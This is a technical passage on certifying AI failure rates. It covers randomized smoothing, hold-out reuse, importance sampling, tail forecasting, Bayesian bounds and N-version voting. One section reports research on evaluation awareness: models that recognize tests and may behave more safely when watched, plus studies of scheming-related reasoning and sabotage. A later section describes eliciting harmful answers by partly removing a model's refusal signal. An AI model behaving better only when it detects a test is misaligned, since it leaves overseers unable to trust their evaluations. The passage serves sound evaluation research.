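1. Add random noise to every pixel of a picture, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Make 100 noisy copies this way, run the original classifier on them and note the most common label, such as "dog".
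2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the original classifier labels "dog".
3. From that count, calculate a 99.9% lower confidence bound, p, on the probability of the label "dog".
4. If p is above one half, answer "dog" and certify the answer within the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 99%, it is 2.33. Step 2 needs new copies because the top label may have come first partly by luck, and measuring it on the same copies would then overstate its probability.

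The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. With a radius of 1, an attacker can switch one pixel value from black to white, or change 1,000 of them by 8 steps out of 255 each.

The guarantee works because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which original classifier would lose the most from such a move. Even for that one, a change of size d leaves the probability of "dog" at no less than

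Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. This stays above one half as long as d is smaller than R. For example, if σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "dog", then p is about 98.9% and R is about 1.1. The proof allows the original classifier to be random itself, so sampled outputs are no obstacle.

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, at 110 seconds each:

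| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate. The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, R is only 3.8σ, and a million copies would raise it to 4.3σ.

The certificate for one picture holds against any attacker who stays within the radius. It guarantees that the answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the operator has to add the noise and take the vote when the system is deployed. Cohen and colleagues also proved that knowing only how often each label appears under noise is not enough to guarantee anything outside the radius, and a rotated picture may well fall there. *An Overview and Prospective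 Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other noise distributions that certify regions of different shapes.

The method doesn't transfer directly to a chatbot, because a chatbot's answers don't come from a fixed list of classes and rewording a question isn't a small change to a set of numbers. A developer could smooth a filter that labels requests "allow" or "block", but would have to define the permitted changes, such as up to three replaced words, and prove a bound for them.

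Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, also propose certificates for small changes to an input, but they bound the chance that a random change causes an error and make no claim about attackers. If one possible change in a million causes an error, a random change is very unlikely to cause one, but an attacker only needs to find one that does.

### Developers who tune on the test

Developers can make a test unrepresentative without meaning to. Suppose they write 100 versions of a prompt, all with a true failure rate of 1%, and try each on the same 1,000 records. If the versions fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows three failures or fewer. Three failures in 1,000 would normally support a 95% upper bound of about 0.8%, so the developers could certify that version as meeting a 0.8% limit even though its true failure rate is 1%.

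If the developers fix all 100 versions before seeing any results, they can divide the 5% risk among them. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, each version then needs 7,598 trials without a failure instead of 2,995, and all of them can use the same records. The calculation is no longer valid if results from one version influence the next. For example, a developer who sees that record 412 failed can add an instruction that fixes little besides that record.

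The usual remedy is a *hold-out set*, a set of test inputs that developers don't use for development. It stays valid only while its results don't guide their choices. How many trials they need therefore depends on how much they learn from each round. For up to ten versions, a limit of 1 in 1,000 and an overall confidence of 95%:

| Procedure | Records in each set | Records in total |
|---|---|---|
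| A fresh set for every version | 5,296 | 52,960 |
| One set, developers hear only "fail" and stop at the first pass | 5,296 | 5,296 |
| One set, developers hear "pass" or "fail" and always continue | 9,922 | 9,922 |
| One set, developers see which records failed | No guarantee from this method | No guarantee from this method |

The second procedure needs only a small correction because the developers stop at the first pass, so every verdict they receive before then is "fail". If they reach a tenth version, it will therefore be the same whichever records were in the test set. If they continue after a pass, the nine earlier verdicts can lead to any of 512 different tenth versions, and the risk calculation has to cover every version they might have written in any round.

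This applies a more general argument from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If the earlier results fit into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories, and the analyst can add up the risk of error across them.

Developers who want an estimate in every round need far more data. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total for T rounds with a fresh set each time as

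T × ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ the chance that any estimate misses it. Ten rounds with a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence take about 300,000 outputs. Ten versions fixed in advance could share about 30,000.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a program that stands between the analyst and the hold-out set and answers questions such as what a model's average score is. If the scores on the training data and the hold-out set are close, the program only confirms this. If they differ, it returns a figure with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hold-out set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) attributes the limit on overfitting to the noisy figures, which leak information about the hold-out set.

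This helps with ordinary accuracy scores but works poorly for rare failures. In a zero-failure test, the system fails if a single record fails, so noise that hides one record's result would also hide whether the system passed. For a certificate, it is simpler to test the final version once on records that no developer has seen.

New records do not help if the developers tuned the system against the judge. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time and its automated judge catches 80% of failures. The developers fix every kind of failure that the judge flags, which lowers the true rate to 0.2%, but the judge catches none of the remaining failures. A tester who still assumes 80% sensitivity would wrongly conclude from 3,750 outputs without a flag that the rate is below 0.1%. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* also warns that a system may look certified while violating its limit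 when an alignment method relies on a learned evaluator. Measuring the judge's sensitivity again on the final version's failures would reveal the problem.

### Models that recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even a random sample of inputs gives a misleading result. Suppose a model recognizes a fraction *a* of the trials, never fails on those, and behaves on the rest as it does in use. Then 2,995 clean trials bound its failure rate in use at 0.1%/(1 − *a*). The bound is 0.2% if the model recognizes half the trials and 1% if it recognizes 90%, and there is no bound if it recognizes them all.

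Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which was which. The models scored between 76% and 89% on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. These figures measure how well models can tell the difference when asked, which may differ from what they consider unprompted during a task.

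Some of this ability comes from the format of the text. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 smaller open models. Of these, 24 beat chance, and the best scored 71%. When they separated the typical look of a benchmark question from its purpose, the best score fell to 62%.

Models sometimes say they suspect a test, and developers track how often. Li and colleagues cite two examples. The testing organization Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. Anthropic reported that the rate of such statements by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Discarding the trials in which a model voices suspicion doesn't solve the problem. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language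 Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished tests from real conversations, but at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of this distinction. A prompt's internal score was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise cautions that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware. A tester therefore cannot measure the share a and correct the bound for it.

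The evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test is weaker. Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 models, which complied 18.0% of the time on average. Adding that a grader would assess the answer lowered compliance to 13.2%. They conclude that tests make models look safer than they are. But adding that the situation was real lowered compliance even more, to 12.2%, so both sentences may simply have made the models more careful by drawing attention to the stakes.

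In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a more direct experiment. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signals that it was being tested, and it then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would be just as cautious in real use.

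Other results show little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a judge flagged awareness in under 5% of runs in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and removing the flagged runs hardly changed the main comparison. These results are reassuring for studies of common behavior, but less so for a certificate, because a gap of one percentage point would be ten times the hospital summarizer's limit.

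A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, if it takes the scenario for fiction and plays along. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to nearly zero. Such an error may keep the developer from getting a certificate, but it does not endanger the customer.

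The best available remedy is to make trials look like real work. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* reports that when testers continued real conversations, models showed about as much awareness of being tested as they did in ordinary traffic. For the summarizer, the tester could send randomly chosen records through the hospitals' live software alongside the day's other work, so that nothing in the input identifies them as trials.

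Testers have few real cases to replay when a claim concerns extreme situations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic on its decision not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on invented scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model's outputs often described the situation as a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real case. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined, for a similar reason, to assess the alignment of a leading model.

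## Failure rates too low for direct testing

Some failure limits require more trials than anyone can run. Certifying the hospital summarizer to a limit of 1 serious error in 1 million would take more than 20 years' worth of records, and the flight computers that Butler and Finelli discuss would need centuries of testing.

Several methods give information about rare failures from far fewer trials than direct testing needs, but they produce different kinds of results. An *estimate* is a best guess, which may be too high or too low. A *lower bound* is a figure that the failure rate is at least as high as, so it can justify rejecting a system. Only an *upper bound*, a figure that the rate does not exceed, can support accepting one.

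| Method | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Samples from a source altered to produce more failures | Estimate |
| Simulation in stages | Severe cases found by starting from milder ones | Estimate |
| Extrapolation | The worst inputs in a small test | Estimate |
| Tree search | Exact probabilities of failing outputs | Lower bound |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | Tests without a failure, plus a prior belief | Upper bound, if the belief is justified |

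### Importance sampling

Suppose the summarizer makes a serious error on one particular record once in 10,000 attempts. A thousand ordinary samples would show no errors 90% of the time. Importance sampling instead draws outputs from an altered version of the model that fails more often, called the *proposal*, and gives each output a weight to correct for the alteration. If P(y) is the probability that the real model produces output y, and Q(y) is the probability that the proposal does, then

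p(x) = sum over failing outputs of P(y) = sum over failing outputs of Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)]

The right-hand side is an average over samples from the proposal, where each failing output counts as P(y)/Q(y) and each good one counts as 0. The tester can calculate P(y) and Q(y) by multiplying the probabilities of the output's tokens under each distribution. The proposal must be able to produce every failing output that the real model can.

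Suppose the proposal fails half the time, and every failing output is 5,000 times as likely from the proposal as from the real model. Each failure then has a weight of 1/5,000. In 1,000 samples about 500 fail, so the estimated failure rate is about 500 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million samples to be as precise.

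The method goes wrong when the proposal misses a kind of failure. Suppose the developer built the proposal with wrong doses in mind, but the real model invents allergies more often:

| Error | Probability, real model | Probability, proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 0.00002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Invented allergy | 0.00008 | 0.000001 | 80 |

A test of 1,000 samples will almost always contain about 500 wrong doses and no invented allergies. The estimate is then 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate, yet the calculated standard error is only 3% of the estimate. About one test in 1,000 will include an invented allergy, and its weight of 80 raises the estimate to 0.08, which is 800 times too high. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average over many tests, but a tester who runs only one will almost always underestimate the rate.

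Drawing half the samples from the real model prevents such extreme weights, because no weight can then exceed 2. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate a failure rate, but not the number needed to establish an upper bound on it. Ruling out an unseen kind of failure at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still take about 30,000 samples from the real model, as many as the ordinary zero-failure test.

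### Harmful answers from safety-trained models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five open models trained to refuse harmful requests. They first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 such requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

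To build a proposal, Angell and colleagues identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and partly removed it. A stronger alteration produces harmful answers more often, but those answers are less like the ones the original model would give, so the weights vary more. To limit this, they blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's and switched back to the original after the first part of the answer. They chose the strength, the blend and the switching point using a tenth of the requests.

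Blending keeps the weights finite, but they can still be large. With an equal blend, each token can at most double the weight, so ten tokens can multiply it by up to 1,024.

The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. However, the ordinary sampling estimates are themselves imprecise. If 10 of 10,000 samples are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the method is accurate for much rarer failures, such as one whose probability they estimated at 5 in a trillion for Phi-4.

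Importance sampling also carries over the judge's mistakes, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the real model's answers, including false alarms. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester needs the developer's cooperation to use it on a closed model.

A low estimated failure rate for one input may not hold for a close variant. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. The rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

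### Rare outputs from random inputs

A tester can also use importance sampling to choose inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random input makes a model choose one particular token. They used temperature 0, so only the inputs were random. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal digits and random Spanish words. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers.

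Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model 4.3 billion times on each kind of input, then gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs. They compared two kinds of importance sampling. One favors input tokens that make the target token more likely, treating each position separately. The other changes the input one token at a time, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

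Another approach, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's internal state on 65,000 ordinary inputs and splits each state into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial states. The method does not have to find an input that triggers the rare output, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Wu and Hilton reported squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which convert to these typical factors between the estimate and the truth:

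| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, positions treated separately | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, one change at a time | 6 | 5 |

Extrapolating from a normal curve, as the certification scheme RoMA also does, lowered the factor on the four-layer model only from 14 to 12.

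These figures overstate the accuracy of all the methods, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the known answers, which a tester with a real system would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero, because it had found no input that produced the token. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. For a safety decision, an overestimate is better than an underestimate, but a method that usually overestimates can still underestimate, so it does not provide an upper bound.

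Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop extrapolation. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a code that nobody can feasibly trace back to its input. Searching for an input that produces a particular code would be hopeless, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one rare event into several more common ones. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a chatbot writes an answer of more than 10,000 tokens. In an initial sample, 10% of prompts produce more than 1,000 tokens. The tester makes small random changes to those prompts, keeps only versions that still pass 1,000 tokens, and finds that 10% of this new group pass 3,000. After another round, 5% of the prompts that pass 3,000 also pass 10,000. The estimate is

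10% × 10% × 5% = 0.05%

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study excessively long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The approach took as few as 200 model outputs and required no access to the models' internal workings. A mathematical formula assembled the prompts from random numbers, so Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use.

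Working in stages requires a failure that varies by degree, as answer length does. A summary with a wrong dose has no obvious milder form to start from. Like importance sampling, the search can also miss a separate group of failures that does not develop from the milder cases it found.

### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the worst inputs in a small test to predict the worst ones in a much larger deployment:

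1. Estimate p(x) for every input in the test.
2. Convert each p(x) to a score, −ln(−ln p(x)), which rises as p(x) rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer inputs.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of inputs raises the highest p(x) to a fixed power. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the highest p(x) is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%. Since 0.01 is 0.001 to the power 2/3, a line through these two points gives the following forecast:

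| Inputs | Forecast of the highest p(x) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1 million | 26% |

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this on Claude models from 2024, with generated requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. In most experiments, they forecast the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance, because this is much cheaper to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores:

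| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the ten highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p(x) | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of inputs with p(x) above a threshold | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test inputs | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

Forecasts of the highest p(x), the probability that prompt x produces a failure, were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The other 28% were off by more than that. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any answer containing a telltale keyword as a failure and estimated p(x) by repeated sampling. The average forecast error in that experiment was a factor of 1.5.

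The main method's forecasts of the highest p(x) were too low 34% of the time. A 95% upper bound can be too low at most 5% of the time, so the forecasts cannot justify accepting a system. A developer can still use them as a warning that a system with no failures in testing is likely to fail in use.

The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and the test inputs always came from the same source as the later inputs. A service with billions of requests a day would require extrapolation by a much larger factor, and its users may change what they ask. A small test can also miss the inputs that matter most. If 1 input in 10,000 always fails and the others almost never do, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of including none of the bad ones, and the ten highest scores would then not reveal that they exist.

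Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to accurately predict the highest p(x) among unseen requests. However, they split 7,725 reworded requests at random into two groups, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both, which made the task easier.

### Adding up failing branches

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on p(x) for one prompt without random sampling. They treat the possible outputs as a tree that starts from an empty answer and grows a new branch for each possible next token. A program searches it as follows:

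1. Calculate the probabilities of the next token and keep the 10 or 20 most likely ones.
2. Score each partial answer by its probability and by how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity on harmful answers.
3. Extend the partial answer with the highest score.
4. When the judge flags a partial answer, add its exact probability to a running total and stop extending it.

The program uses half its budget this way. It then uses the rest to follow the most promising branches toward the end of the answer, choosing the most likely token at each step.

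Suppose the search finds two failing branches. One begins with a token of probability 2%, followed by a token of probability 1%, so its probability is 0.02%. The other has a probability of 0.005%. No output can belong to both, so p(x) is at least 0.025%. A poor search can make this bound lower than necessary, but not too high. The bound needs no confidence level, but it assumes that the judge is right and that a harmful partial answer remains harmful whatever comes next.

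With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling produced between 11 and 95 answers, depending on the model, prompt and settings, and none were harmful. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound was therefore always zero, and the upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. With the same budget, the tree search proved a positive lower bound in every case except Phi-4 at temperature 0.2. These positive bounds ranged from below 1 in 10^33 to about 1 in 750,000.

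For the prompt with the largest lower bound, the upper bound from sampling was 10%. These bounds would justify rejecting the model under a limit of 1 failure in 1 million on that prompt, but not accepting it under a limit of 1%. In most of the experiments the judge was a list of three terms, so the bound applies to any answer containing at least one of them, whether or not it would have helped anyone do harm.

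In principle, the tree could also give an upper bound of one minus the total probability of the finished answers that the judge has passed. But to show that p(x) is below 0.1%, the search would have to finish and check answers that together make up 99.9% of the output distribution. That might be possible for one-word answers but not for long ones.

An input's failure probability p(x) contributes to the population failure rate in proportion to how often that input arrives. If p(x) is at least 10% for a request that makes up 2% of use, the population failure rate is at least 0.2%, which would be enough to reject the summarizer under its limit of 0.1%.

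### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can get an upper bound from fewer tests only by adding outside information as a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few people could justify a complete prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief about the failure rate and assumes the worst prior consistent with it. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues set out the method in 2011, and Salako and Zhao applied it to correlated tests.

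Suppose an assessor is 80% sure, before any testing, that the summarizer's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The claim is that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the rate in that range least likely to give a clean test. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where a clean test does the least to rule a system out. After n independent tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

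0.8 × 0.9999^n / (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

This is 90.8% after 1,000 tests and reaches 95% after 1,731. The number of tests depends heavily on the initial belief:

| Initial confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The 95% here is the assessor's degree of belief in the claim, unlike the confidence level of the ordinary test, which needs 2,995 trials and no prior. The last row shows the danger that an assessor who is sure enough at the start does not have to test at all. The number of tests also depends on exactly what the assessor believes. If the assessor is 80% sure only that the rate is at most 1 in 2,000, the claim needs 3,114 tests without a failure.

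A single failure reduces the worst-case confidence in the claim to zero, unless the assessor can also justify a belief about how likely perfection is. This is because the stated belief is consistent with every system within the 1 in 10,000 range being perfect, and a failure rules out a perfect system.

The initial 80% therefore has to rest on evidence that a skeptical customer would accept, not just on the developer's general confidence in the product. A record of similar models, tested in the same way, would help if about four in five of them had turned out to have failure rates that low. An importance-sampling estimate might also help, but it could have missed a kind of failure.

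For much rarer failures, the assessor's confidence comes almost entirely from the prior. For example, 2,995 clean tests barely support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1 million. Even in the most favorable case, where the assessor believes the system may be perfect, the assessor must be 94.99% sure of the claim before testing to be 95% sure afterward, so the tests add about 0.01 percentage points.

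### Littlewood and Strigini on ultra-high dependability

Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that no evidence available before a system enters service could support a claimed failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. They considered testing, the quality of the development process and experience with earlier products, separately and together.

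Their argument about testing starts with an assessor who knows little about a program in advance. If it runs for some length of time without a failure, the chance that it will run for the same length of time again is only about even. Prior knowledge helps, but slowly. With one convenient prior, an exponential curve for the failure rate, the time the program has an even chance of surviving is

time expected before the test + length of the failure-free test

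Suppose an assessor initially gives the program an even chance of running for 100,000 hours without a failure. If it then runs for a year without failing, the assessor can raise that figure to about 109,000 hours. To reach a billion hours, the assessor would have to start with an estimate close to a billion.

Evidence about process and past use can't justify belief in a failure rate of one in a billion hours either. Good development practices probably reduce failures, but nobody had measured the effect well enough to infer such a low rate. A developer's earlier products may have run for years without trouble, but that record is also limited, and the assessor has to show that the new product is similar enough for the record to be relevant. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining these kinds of evidence would strengthen a claim, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. They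 favored designs in which safety depends less on software.

They reviewed the argument in 2011 and stood by its main conclusion. They had claimed only that nobody could demonstrate such reliability in advance, not that it was impossible to achieve. The good safety record of airliner software that Daniels and Tudor cite is compatible with the argument, because it comes from decades of flights after regulators had approved the aircraft.

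## Majority voting and the lesson of N-version programming

A developer who cannot test for a very low failure rate may try to build a reliable system from less reliable parts by running a model several times and returning the answer most runs agree on. Engineers have tried the same idea with ordinary software since the 1970s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write separate programs for one specification, and the system takes the majority output. Calculations of the system's reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently, but experiments showed that they do not.

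### Three votes on one input

Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, as when a model approves or refuses a refund. A majority vote over three samples of one input fails if two or three of them are wrong, which has probability

3 × p(x)² × (1 − p(x)) + p(x)³ = 3p(x)² − 2p(x)³

If p(x) is 10%, the vote fails 2.8% of the time. At 50% voting makes no difference, and above 50% it makes failure more likely. The effect on a whole system therefore depends on how its failures are spread over inputs. These three systems all fail 10% of the time on a single attempt:

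| Samples per vote | Every input fails 10% of the time | 10% of inputs always fail | One sixth of inputs fail 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10% | 11.4% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 10% | 12.6% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% | 16.7% |

For a fixed input, the three draws are independent because the decoder uses new random numbers each time. Draws on the same input are not independent across the population, because a failure on the first draw suggests that the input is hard. After one failure, the chance that a second draw on the same input also fails is 10% in the first system, 100% in the second and 60% in the third.

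The chance that two draws on a random input both fail is the average of p(x)². By the definition of variance,

average of p(x)² = (population failure rate)² + variance of p(x) across inputs

If failures were independent, there would be only the first term. The second term is the between-input variance, which the intra-input correlation is based on. A developer who knows only that a system fails 10% of the time cannot tell which column of the table applies.

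### More than two possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, wrong answers can differ from each other. A *plurality* vote releases the most common answer, even if fewer than half the samples gave it. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Over 100 samples, any answer would rarely get more than half the votes, but the right one would almost always get the most. If the other 60% all went to a single wrong answer, a plurality vote would almost always release that answer instead.

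Votes among a few samples often end in ties. With three samples in the scattered case, at least two agree on the right answer 35% of the time and on a wrong one 17% of the time. In the remaining 48%, all three differ. Whoever makes the claim has to specify whether the system then picks an answer at random, passes the question to a person or counts the tie as a failure.

Voting also needs a rule for deciding whether two outputs agree. Two discharge summaries rarely have the same wording, so the hospital summarizer's developer would have to hold the vote on something simpler, such as the doses and allergies in each draft. Any program that extracts those details can also make mistakes.

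Agreement measures how consistently a model gives an answer, not whether the answer is correct. If system B repeats the same wrong answer on the 1% of inputs it always fails, its votes on those inputs will be unanimous.

### Functional clustering

Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, apply plurality voting to computer programs and abstain when agreement is weak. Programs with different text can do the same thing, so the method compares their behavior:

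1. Sample n programs for one task.
2. Ask a model to write test inputs, without the expected answers.
3. Run every program on every input, and group the programs whose outputs all match.
4. If the largest group contains at least a share τ of the programs, return one of them. Otherwise, give no answer.

Let C be the true probability that the model writes a program with the returned program's behavior. If C is below the threshold τ, the chance that the sample still reaches the threshold is at most

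e^(−nD), where D = τ × ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) × ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C))

Ravuri and Amarasinghe use 100 programs and give a bound of about one in a million when C is 20 percentage points below the threshold. That figure is right only when the threshold is toward either end of its range. With a threshold of 60% and a C of 40%, D is 0.081 and the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

Either figure limits only the chance that random sampling makes a rare program look common. If a model writes the same wrong program 90% of the time, C is 90% and the method will almost certainly return that program at a threshold of 60%. The test inputs can also miss a difference between programs. Two programs that disagree on 1% of inputs will match on all 100 random test inputs 37% of the time.

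On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Ravuri and Amarasinghe sampled 50 programs per task from each of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. They left out seven tasks with more than one valid output, which the method cannot handle. On the other 212, a single program was right 35% of the time on average, and always returning the largest group's program was right 51% of the time. The method answered 36.8% of tasks with a threshold set to keep errors among the returned answers to 2%, and 15.6% with a threshold that allowed no errors.

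They chose these thresholds on the same tasks they used to measure the error rates, so neither rate is an upper bound for new tasks. The error-free 15.6% is only 33 tasks. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, 33 correct answers would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 8.7%.

Most of the errors that survived were shared misreadings. On 14 of the tasks, the programs in the largest group ignored a constraint in the question. Without those 14, the share of tasks answered at zero errors would rise from 15.6% to 27.3%. On HumanEval, an easier set of problems, four wrong answers passed the threshold. The model had misunderstood the instructions in all four cases, and it answered correctly after Ravuri and Amarasinghe added a clarifying sentence to each problem. They also report that mixing two models helped, because one model often repeated a misreading that the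 other did not share.

### The independence assumption

N-version programming grew out of hardware design, where a system can run three copies of a part and outvote a broken one. Copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so in 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed having separate teams write each version. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million. Butler and Finelli show that, by the same reasoning, three versions that each fail on one input in a million would give a system that fails on three in a trillion. Such a claim would rest on tests of the individual versions, although nobody could test the combined system long enough to confirm it.

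Engineers were already using the idea in the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe response to disagreement, which a system that must keep running lacks.

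Some advocates also expected voting to save money, because each version would need less testing. One suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other.

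Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, so that the screening would not remove shared mistakes. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

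Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But they often failed together:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

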